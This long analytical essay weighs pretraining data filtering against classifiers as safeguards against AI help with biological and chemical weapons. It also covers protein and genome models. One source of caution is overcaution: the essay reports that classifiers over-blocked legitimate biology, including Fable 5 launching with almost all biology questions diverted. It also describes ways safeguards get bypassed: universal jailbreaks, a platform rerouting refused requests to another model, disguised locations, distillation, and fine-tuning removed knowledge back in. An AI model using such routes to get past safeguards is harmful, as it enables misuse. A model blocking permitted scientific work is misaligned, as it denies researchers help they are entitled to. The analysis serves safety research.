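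These points are strongest as an argument about priorities. Anthropic doesn't need to show that filtering is useless. It only needs to show that a narrow filter does little, that a broad one costs a lot, and that the same effort achieves more when spent on classifiers. A company that serves only closed-weight models can make that choice, because it controls every conversation. Wei didn't extend the argument to every subject, and thought filtering might still suit areas with few legitimate uses, or papers on methods for controlling AI systems. (Chen and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about research on how AI systems might deceive people.)

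The published experiment supports the claim about narrow filtering, since a drop of 2.9 points is small. It offers much less support for the claim about losses in science. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering hurt chemistry and biology first, but the filter they chose caused no significant loss in those subjects. Wei was presumably describing much broader filters, and gave no figures for them. The concern about models looking things up is well founded, because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

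### What the classifiers do

Anthropic had already set out its alternative in detail when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The plan in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes these measures:

- classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous ones
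- slower and more powerful classifiers that search past conversations for attacks
- manual vetting of users who need access without the real-time classifiers
- rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for people who report a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that works for most questions on a subject
- outside firms that watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials
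- procedures for responding quickly when someone finds a weakness

Filtering the training data is not on the list.

In a public challenge to bypass an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people succeeded on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions. Only four got the model to answer all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. The extracted answers were usually less detailed than those of an unprotected model. Anthropic warned that the classifiers in its products were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, so they might be easier to bypass.

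Another Anthropic test provides the strongest support for Wei's point about updating. Anthropic used earlier attacks to generate variations and trained a new classifier on them, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two. Putting a new classifier into service could take days, but that is still far quicker than pretraining again with a different filter.

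Classifiers make mistakes on harmless biology too. In the same test, the system's block rate for difficult but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. That rate is high, but Anthropic can correct these mistakes later or exempt trusted users, whereas a filter's mistakes stay in the weights and affect everyone who uses the model.

### An unconfirmed claim about Opus 4

One forum participant wrote that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN material out of Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the capability level that requires ASL-3 protections, but that the model did not end up clearly below it. Anthropic then supposedly concluded that keeping more capable models below that level would mean removing too much biology and chemistry.

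This claim is unconfirmed. The "classification" that Anthropic mentions in the Opus 4 system card could mean such a filter or something else. The published safeguards report doesn't settle this either, because it covers protections around the finished model and Anthropic removed sensitive material from it.

Anthropic has described the ASL-3 decision as a precaution it took because Opus 4 was doing better on the company's tests. Those results are equally consistent with a filter that removed too little and with no filter at all. If the claim is true, Anthropic filtered a leading model's training data and still needed the classifiers, which would be the best real-world support for Wei's position.

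### O'Brien's questions

Kyle O'Brien replied on the forum that he was glad Wei had shared Anthropic's experience, but he thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction.

He wanted to know the ratio of dangerous knowledge to harmless science lost through Anthropic's filtering. He asked whether the company had used a simple blocklist or several stages of screening, and whether it had tried to restore the harmless science with further training on safe data. He also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. He said that in his own project, replacing them with more general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic had used random web text instead, it might have blamed filtering for an avoidable loss.

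O'Brien also asked whether the tests were textbook exams or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The August 2025 post answers some of these questions for one experiment. The classifiers were fairly sophisticated, and the tests were mostly textbook exams. The replacement text came from a larger pool, though the researchers don't say whether they favoured biology when drawing from it. But Wei may have been describing later work. Another participant noticed that several of Wei's points were predictions, and suspected that Anthropic had moved on to cheaper methods.

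Cost would not have prevented small experiments. At two dollars an hour, the chip time for one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would come to about $31,000, a trivial sum for a company like Anthropic. Testing a broad filter on a model of the size Anthropic sells would settle the argument, but it would cost far more. It is also disputed whether more capable models can infer what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford found that their version of filtering worked better on larger models.

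O'Brien's questions don't refute Wei, who may have good answers that Anthropic prefers to keep private. But the argument depends mostly on the claim about harm to science, which outsiders can't check.

Wei wrote about making models "truly unhelpful" with the relevant chemistry and biology, which is a very demanding goal. One participant asked whether this was more than people demand of other safeguards, and it seems to be. Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to stop every attack, so it uses several imperfect measures together. A filter that removed a third of a model's dangerous knowledge would fall short of Wei's goal but could still be worth having if its drawbacks were small.

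### Whether classifiers make filtering redundant

A participant who tried to reconstruct Wei's reasoning raised a more general objection. Even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge, left everything else intact and resisted fine-tuning, the model could still find the knowledge through a web search. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to search for it or monitor the model's behavior. If those safeguards worked, they would also work for an unfiltered model, so the filter would be unnecessary.

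The conclusion follows only if the other safeguards never fail. Let *s* be the chance that an attack gets past them, *u* the chance that an unfiltered model then gives help that matters, and *f* the fraction of such help that a filter prevents. The filter reduces the chance of a successful attack by

$$s \times u \times f$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an unfiltered model always helps once its safeguards fail, and that a filter prevents a third of that help. If 20 percent of attacks get past the safeguards, the filter stops nearly 7 percent of all attacks from succeeding, but if only 2 percent get past, it stops less than 1 percent. So the objection is partly right, because better classifiers leave fewer attacks for a filter to stop.

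In its 2025 plan, Anthropic estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on about 10–20% of days, or fewer. It was willing to accept this because it thought a novice would need weeks or months of steady help to make a weapon, and because jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse. Filtering the training data would add some protection on days when such a jailbreak was available.

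How much a filter would add depends on the attacker. Someone skilled enough to get past the classifiers may also be able to find the right papers and paste them in, which makes *f* smaller for the most capable attackers. A filter would do more against a novice who has copied a jailbreak from the internet and doesn't know which papers to look for.

Anthropic has since written that controlling what a model knows would be a "more robust protection" than refusals and classifiers, which leave the knowledge in the weights. In the same research post, it calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with one fixed set of abilities. This objection concerns a drawback of filtering and implies that Anthropic thinks filtering could add protection.

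### Stolen weights

The redundancy argument is weakest when someone steals the model. A thief can run the weights without any classifiers, so *s* becomes 1 and only protections inside the weights remain. The model's trained tendency to refuse is one of these, but fine-tuning removes it easily.

In the safeguards report, Anthropic considers thieves who use the model's weights privately and thieves who remove the safeguards and make the model widely available. In both cases, it relies on preventing the theft. It judges that its security would make stealing the weights very hard for the vast majority of attackers, and that it would probably notice a widely available copy and act to shut it down.

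Filtering would help much more if a stolen model spread across the internet than if only the thief used it. Whoever steals the weights of a leading model is likely to be a government or a very capable criminal group, and a government could collect the missing papers and fine-tune the model on them. Most people who downloaded the model from the internet would lack the resources to do this. That situation would resemble an open-weight release, where the case for filtering is strongest.

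A model's abilities can also spread without theft of its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes rivals that used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic says the safeguards don't carry over to the copies. A filter's effect might carry over in part, since a model can't pass on facts it never learned. But Anthropic also found that distilled models can help people reach dangerous abilities in biology even when the collected answers contain little about the subject, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. A filter aimed at weapons knowledge wouldn't remove that reasoning.

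The risk that someone will steal a model's weights is a good reason to want a filter, but a weak filter would still be ineffective. If the filter in Anthropic's experiment performed the same way on a leading model, a stolen copy would keep two thirds of its margin above random guessing on the exam.

### One model for the public and one for scientists

O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid hindering scientific work. He suggested that only a fairly small group of scientists needs advanced dual-use biology, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. If so, a developer doesn't have to give everyone the same model.

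The developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version would go through the usual post-training and serve more than 99 percent of users. O'Brien guessed that this version might be useful in biology up to about the first year of a PhD. The specialist version would be pretrained further on the material the filter removed and other sensitive data, and then post-trained. Only registered users, such as biologists, would have access to it.

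This addresses Wei's main objection, because a broad filter would no longer take the knowledge away from the scientists who need it. The developer would also avoid paying twice for the most expensive stage of training. A weakness of filtering also helps somewhat, since a filtered model can learn the missing subject if it gets enough data.

The proposal has drawbacks that O'Brien's short comment doesn't cover. The developer would have to post-train, test and maintain two models for every release. A model that learns biology late may not connect it to the rest of its knowledge as well as one that learns it from the start, and nobody has published a test of this at the scale of a leading model. A thief would try to steal the specialist version, though the developer could keep it on fewer and better-guarded machines. Wei's point about search still applies to the general version.

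Anthropic has adopted part of this idea with Fable and Mythos, by restricting access without training separate models. The two share their weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use that model, and life scientists can apply for advanced abilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program. This is much cheaper than training two models, and Anthropic can change a user's access at any time. But a jailbreak of the public version could expose all the knowledge in the scientists' version.

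Anthropic called filtering blunt in research that tries to get both advantages. The company reports that training can confine dual-use knowledge to a removable part of a model's weights. In principle, a developer could then train one model and serve it with that part to scientists and without it to everyone else.

### Classifiers also block legitimate biology

Wei objected that broad filtering would make models less useful to scientists. By mid-2026, Anthropic's classifiers were having the same effect on its strongest public models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with ordinary questions, but the alternative was to delay the model for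 weeks or months.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. People could again ask Fable 5 about their lab results or homework. But the system still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

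Opus 5.5 followed in September with the same expanded restrictions, although Anthropic said expert testers found that the model struggled to produce original ideas and made scientific errors that non-experts missed.

Filtering is no longer the only method that places a significant burden on scientists. As models get stronger, both filters and classifiers have to cover more ordinary biology to give the same assurance. The classifier still has a large practical advantage. Anthropic fixed most of Fable 5's excess blocking within weeks. If it had removed the biology from the pretraining data instead, the patients and students would not have got it back until the next model. Scientists can also apply for an exemption from a classifier. But a fair comparison should include the harm to science from both methods, and Wei's post included it only for filtering.

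### The misuse cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five biological cases. Anthropic says all the people involved were working scientists and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It banned the accounts it found, partly because the users had disguised their locations to get around its regional restrictions.

Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers. The platform's developer had set it up to send refused questions to a competitor's model. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with older, weaker Claude models. Anthropic believes its classifiers kept the researcher from using the stronger ones, and estimates that Claude's help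 was mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design.

In the third case, somebody used Opus 5 for about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly with therapeutic goals, and the classifier allowed most of that work too. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge what an expert might do with a new molecule. The company concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, because it can't reliably tell what a user intends. In its view, the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

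A narrow filter would have done little in these cases. The scientists already had expert knowledge, and much of the help they wanted was with planning, analysis and writing. A filter broad enough to hinder them would have had to remove much of the biology that drug developers use, as Wei feared.

The cases also pose a problem for O'Brien's proposal. He assumed that the people who need dual-use biology are mostly different from the people who might misuse it. In these cases they were the same people, so checking that users are scientists would not be enough, and the developer would also have to decide which scientists to trust.

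They also expose a weakness in relying on access controls. The operator of the platform in the first case returned under new identities within days of being banned. Vetting works only if the company knows who is using its model, and these users had taken steps to hide their identities. A filtered general model would offer the same limited knowledge of biology to anyone who logged in under a false name, an advantage no classifier with exemptions can match.

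Anthropic chose these five cases as examples, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases involves a novice, perhaps because the classifiers deter novices, because few try, or because Anthropic had other reasons for choosing experts. A filter would probably help most against novices, but the cases contain almost no evidence about them.

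## Removing tokens instead of documents, and what happens as models grow

Wei objected to filtering mainly because it removes too much ordinary science along with the dangerous material. Some of that loss comes from deleting whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both did. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford tried deleting only the relevant words. They also trained models of different sizes to see whether filtering works better or worse as models grow.

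### Cutting words out of a page

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pretraining it learns a little from trying to predict each one. A developer can therefore keep a document in the training data but prevent the model from learning to predict particular tokens in it.

One document in Rathi and Radford's collection is about growing vegetables with very little water and briefly mentions two bacteria that contaminate food. A document filter that targets medical content must either keep the whole document, including the mention of bacteria, or remove it all, while a token filter can remove only that mention.

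Such passing mentions are common. Only about 23 percent of the documents in the collection contained no medical tokens. The document filter flagged 18 percent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. It therefore deleted a lot of harmless text while leaving medical passages scattered through the documents it kept. Models can learn from such scattered text, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

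The researchers tried two kinds of token filter. Masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Replacement swaps them for a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them. For both, a small classifier used the words on either side to identify medical tokens, because a word like "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program.

The researchers compared the methods by training models with 521 million weights at many filtering thresholds, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When both methods reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did.

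### Medicine as a stand-in

The researchers filtered out medical content and tried to preserve biology. They chose a harmless subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities even without a filter.

Medicine here included clinical information, physiology, immunology and virology, but not psychiatry or public health. That line is somewhat arbitrary, as it would be for dangerous knowledge. But medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary and plenty of labelled examples. Weapons-related knowledge is rarer, and experts may disagree about which parts of it are dangerous, so it would probably be harder to filter.

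### What a 7,000-fold loss of efficiency means

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which spans more than two orders of magnitude in training compute. Rathi and Radford measured how well each one predicted medical research articles, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to predict them equally well. The loss of compute efficiency is the ratio

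$$S = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

where the top is the compute spent on the filtered model and the bottom is the compute that would have bought the same performance without a filter. For the largest model, *S* was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token replacement. In other words, the developer paid for a large model and got, in medicine only, the equivalent of one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

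The most efficient way to use a hundred times more compute is to train a model about ten times larger on about ten times more text. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-weight model with document filtering was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model with 330 million weights, and the one with token replacement was about as good as an ordinary model with 20 million. Even the smallest model in the series was larger than that, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the curve beyond the measured models and should be treated as a rough estimate.

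The loss grew with model size for both document and token filtering. In models of up to 521 million weights, waiting to filter until 40 percent of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective.

A 7,000-fold loss doesn't mean the model has a seven-thousandth as much medical knowledge. On two medical exams, the document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored close to chance, so the difference between 30-fold and 7,000-fold losses was much less visible. It was clearer when the models had to write answers to health questions. One token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, described a cold as a lack of heat. Scores in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology.

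### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same to a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP. RMU scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, the one trained with token replacement needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to recover, which Rathi and Radford round to ten. The one trained with masking needed 3 times as much, and the document-filtered one 1.5 times as much.

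The tenfold figure applies to one version of token filtering. Document filtering had only a small advantage over unlearning, a weaker result than in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two papers used different subjects, models and tests.

Unlearning weakened faster than filtering as the models grew, so filtering's relative advantage increased. But under every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover the removed knowledge. An attacker with the resources to fine-tune a large model would need much less compute to do so than to train one.

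### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. If removing dangerous knowledge had a similar effect, a filtered model might not recognise a dangerous question well enough to refuse it.

To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then gave them new questions of both kinds. The model with token replacement refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. This may depend on the details of the training, because the same model refused fewer ordinary questions in a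 version of the test where it had to give a single refusal signal instead of a sentence.

The researchers' explanation is that refusing questions about a subject missing from the training data is fairly easy, because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxicity is harder to detect, because an insult can consist entirely of familiar words.

But unfamiliarity is a crude signal. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer could probably teach a filtered model to refuse all questions about the missing subject, but not to answer only the safe ones.

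### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the model

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this made the models less capable in general.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce the effect of labelling errors. They kept the unwanted text in the training data but controlled where the model stored what it learned. Before training, they reserved a small set of weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

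The advantage over filtering comes from how this method handles text that the classifier misses. A filtered model learns from that text as it would from any other. In this method, the reserved weights already specialise in the subject, so they tend to absorb the missed text too.

The researchers measured the effect in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on roughly 1 million tokens of it. In effect, less than 1 percent of the missed text had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas all of it would have leaked with a filter. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

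In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared their method with one filter that deleted only biology articles and a stricter one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning for their model and 50 for an RMU model. It also took 350 steps with the strict filter and 325 with the looser one, so their method had no real advantage over filtering in preventing relearning. Their method also needed about 5 or 6 percent more compute to reach the same general ability.

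These models were too small for an exam like WMDP, so all the results measure how well they predict text. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method, like filtering, to be weak against information that a user supplies in the prompt.

### A larger study of scale

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took this idea further with models of up to 5 billion weights. They gave each of four sensitive subjects its own removable module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One training run produced a model that could be served with any combination of modules, which would make O'Brien's two-version proposal much cheaper. A developer could also delete the modules before releasing the weights.

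For comparison, the team trained ordinary filtered models at seven sizes, starting at 50 million weights. Here, the filter kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered models on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on general text and virology. The removable modules followed the same pattern.

This supports Rathi and Radford's finding, since a mostly different team found the same trend with different subjects and larger models. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because the team trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above.

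Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the trend. A small model is still learning how sentences work, which it can learn from any text, so losing the physics papers has little effect. A larger model has already learned this, so most of what it would still gain from the papers is physics, which it doesn't learn if they are filtered out.

They also tested what happens when labels are missing, using models with 800 million weights. With only half of the training data labelled, the filtered models predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training, compared with 60 percent for the modules. A filter that misses half of its target seems to achieve little, at least at this size.

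### Could a model work out what is missing?

In principle, a capable enough model could work out what the filter removed by reasoning from ordinary chemistry and biology, as a scientist might. The developer could prevent this by removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning, but that would make the model much less useful, because it needs the same knowledge and skills for legitimate work. News reports, histories and novels also mention things whose technical details the filter removed, and such a model could learn something from each mention.

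*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that models can make such inferences. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning.

The model had already learned about Paris, so this result only required matching a new label to a known place. To reconstruct a missing technical method, a model would have to produce something it was never trained on. Some details of laboratory work, which people often find by trial and error, may not follow from general principles at all.

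A closer test is whether a model can go beyond the knowledge of its time. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers showed it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave it 100 attempts at each problem in a new set. It solved some of them, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which turned a program that encoded a message into one that decoded it.

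Models trained on the modern web did far better, but the old-text models improved slowly and steadily as they grew, which is what we would expect if the objection is right. The test is also much harder than the one a filtered model would face, because a model trained on text from 1930 or earlier has to make up for missing all of computing, while a filtered model would be missing only a small piece of modern science.

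Researchers can also mistake information that leaked through a filter for information the model reconstructed from the remaining data. Levine and colleagues tried to filter later text out of the training data, but the finished model still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. This information presumably came from mislabelled documents or modern introductions to old books.

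*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights, trained on modern data without text about the programming language Rust, correctly predicted about 52 percent of the terms in a set of Rust documents, compared with 76 percent for the unfiltered model. The filtered model presumably relied on its knowledge of other languages and of English. When the missing text was restored, smaller filtered models caught up using only about 5 percent of the text on the subject that an unfiltered model had needed, and this share did not clearly change with size. General knowledge therefore seems to replace part of what a filter removes and to make the rest quick to learn. However, Rust has many closely related languages, and dangerous knowledge may have fewer closely related subjects.

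### Why the trend doesn't settle the matter

The measured trend seems to contradict the objection, since larger models were worse at making up for missing text, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. But the comparison matters. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. Suppose that the error on medical text falls with compute *C* as $C^{-\alpha}$ without a filter and as $C^{-\beta}$ with one, where *β* is smaller than *α*. Then

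$$S \propto C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_{\text{unfiltered}} \propto C^{\,\beta/\alpha}$$

The loss of efficiency and the filtered model's ability in medicine both grow with compute. In a hypothetical case where *β* is half of *α*, 10,000 times more compute would make the loss of efficiency 100 times larger. It would also make the filtered model as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 100 times more compute than before. The filter would look more effective on the chart even as the model got better at medicine.

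The finding that filtering gets more effective with scale supports using a filter, but it doesn't show that a large filtered model would be safe. That effectiveness is measured against an unfiltered model, while an attacker cares about how much the released model can help.

The studies also can't show what happens when a model becomes good at reasoning, because none of the filtered models they tested reasoned well. They mostly measured how well a model predicts the next token of an article, rather than how well it works through a scientific problem over many steps. A model might gain little from general science until it can reason well enough to use it, and then gain a lot, which tests on small models wouldn't reveal in advance. Leading models are also far larger than 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues say they haven't checked whether the trend continues to that size. OpenAI's comparison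 of gpt-oss with o4-mini involved much stronger models, but it mainly tested the effect of halving some datasets, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* covers models of proteins, not text.

Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the effect of filtering could grow with model size at first, then shrink once models can learn a dangerous ability from the few documents that slip through, or from a few examples they find with a search tool. Shilov and colleagues raise a related concern, citing research on data poisoning, the planting of harmful documents in training data. That research found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, larger models will need more accurate filters.

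A direct test would remove a known result from a model's knowledge, along with anything that gives the result away, and ask the model to derive it again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes this to find out whether models can make discoveries. It suggests starting with mathematics and algorithms, and mentions removing an established physics equation as a later step. For filtering, the useful version would repeat the test on a series of strong models with a harmless piece of laboratory science. If larger models succeeded more often, the objection would be right, and the results would give some idea of how soon it would matter.

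Even then, Rathi and Radford think that filtering would still help. A model that had to work out a dangerous method would need to write out much of its reasoning, which would give a classifier reading it many more chances to detect the danger than if the model recalled the answer. This is a good argument for filtering a closed-weight model, but not an open-weight one.

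## Biological sequence models: viral data left out

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations and, increasingly, to design new proteins and genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute published with several partners in October 2026, calls data filtering "the safeguard of choice" for the large, general-purpose models in this field.

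Developers filtered the training data of some of the best-known biological models, but most models in the field have no documented safeguard. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models. Leaving aside the leading language models, only 1.4 percent had a documented safeguard, which implies about 17 models. Of those, 35 percent, or about six, had filtered training data, and 65 percent used some safety method after pretraining. The six include Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, the main public cases of filtering for dangerous knowledge outside language models.

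### Sequences instead of sentences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. DNA is written with only four letters. A protein model such as ESM-2 learns to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string, while a genome model such as Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of DNA. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* (2025), only about 2 percent of human DNA encodes proteins. A genome model therefore trains on much that a protein model doesn't, including the stretches that control when genes are active.

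Guessing letters in a sequence teaches a model biology because natural selection tends to weed out harmful mutations. If thousands of related proteins have the same amino acid in the same position, changing it probably breaks the protein, so a model that has learned to expect that amino acid has learned something about how the protein works. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, says its protein models are trained to predict "the amino acids that evolution selects".

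Protein and genome sequences can't offend anyone, so a developer who leaves out viral sequences for safety does so only because of what the model might help someone do. DNA from an identifiable person could raise privacy concerns, but that is no reason to remove viruses.

Such a filter is also easier to specify than one for text. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove viral sequences by their labels, then any others that closely resemble them. Nobody has to write rules for what makes a document harmful, which Chen and colleagues found difficult at Anthropic. The developer still has to decide which viruses matter, but the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open mostly avoided that question by removing very broad groups.

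Filtering also suits these models because developers often release them with open weights, which leaves few other safeguards in place.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, released Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on over 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. The training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. NVIDIA lists the same exclusion for the first Evo model. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) gives ethical and safety risks as the reason.

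A year later, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reported that the exclusion had made the model worse at predicting human virus sequences and at related tasks. When testers tried to get it to generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". This is good evidence that Evo 2 is bad at human viruses, but without a matching model also trained on the missing genomes, it is harder to say how much of that is due to the filter.

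Evo 2's training data did include bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors may one day use custom-made phages against infections that resist antibiotics, and Arc's researchers have used Evo 2 to design some. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and inhibited the target bacteria. In the New York Times, Zimmer (2026) described Arc's AI-designed viruses as a hope for medicine and a disturbing sign that somebody might eventually invent a dangerous pathogen this way. Arc included some viruses in the training data and excluded others to try to allow the medical uses without helping anyone design such a pathogen.

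ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion weights, the smallest version of ESM3 and the only open one. Its developers removed from the training data proteins unique to viruses, proteins from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and anything that closely resembled either. ESM3 also accepts keywords describing what a protein should do, and the developers deleted those associated with viruses and toxins, about 14 percent of the total.

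ESM3's developers trained a matching model on unfiltered data. They had both models predict mutation effects that laboratories had already measured, then calculated how well the predictions correlated with the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions ranked the mutations in the same order as the measurements, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| ESM3-open | Without the filter | With the filter |
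|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, viral proteins (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mutation effects, other proteins (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins (score from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.17 is about what a simple table of common amino-acid substitutions achieves, with no knowledge of the particular protein. On that task, the filter seems to have removed nearly everything specific to viruses. There was fairly little to remove, because the unfiltered model wasn't very good at viral mutations either. The filter reduced the model's ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins much less, presumably because all proteins fold according to the same physics, which the model could learn from non-viral proteins.

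The model card for Biohub's *ESMC*, a larger open protein model from 2026 built by a team that includes several of ESM3's developers, lists the databases used for training and doesn't mention excluding viral data. Biohub reports that it tested the model for worrying abilities before release. It also reports that its website restricts requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins, but those restrictions don't apply to downloaded copies of the model.

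Leaving out viruses would defeat the purpose of some models. *Protein Set Transformer*, for example, presents a model for studying viruses. The model's developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in the training data infect humans. That figure is reassuring, but it also suggests they could have removed those viruses and lost very little data.

### ESM-2 with and without viral proteins

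The UK AI Security Institute published the most careful test of this kind of filter in October 2026. The researchers trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. ESM-2 was a sensible choice because many developers build on it. Of the 253 fine-tuned biology models that Epoch AI found, 58 started from ESM-2.

At each size, the team trained one model on a large public protein database and others on filtered versions of it. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 percent of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8 percent. The team trained every model for the same number of steps.

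The researchers then tested three abilities:

- filling in hidden amino acids, which is the task the models train on
- predicting the effects of mutations, scored by correlation with laboratory measurements as for ESM3-open
- predicting contacts, meaning which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds

On the first test, filtering made the models worse at viral proteins at every size. The researchers measured this by the rise in the model's average error, $\Delta$, which is on a logarithmic scale. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct amino acid (its geometric mean) then changes by a factor of

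$$e^{-\Delta}$$

For the model with 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.161, so the typical probability fell by about 15 percent. On other proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, so the typical probability changed by less than 1 percent.

The narrowest filter raised the same model's error on viral proteins by 0.102. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries but had only 1.6 times the effect. A developer who wanted to lose as little data as possible could get most of the benefit from the narrow filter. But the broad one had almost no effect on performance on non-viral proteins, so there was little reason to avoid it unless the model was meant for virologists. By these measures, the loss of useful science that worried Wei in language models seems to be smaller for proteins.

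The other two tests showed smaller or later effects. The table shows how results on viral proteins changed after the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data.

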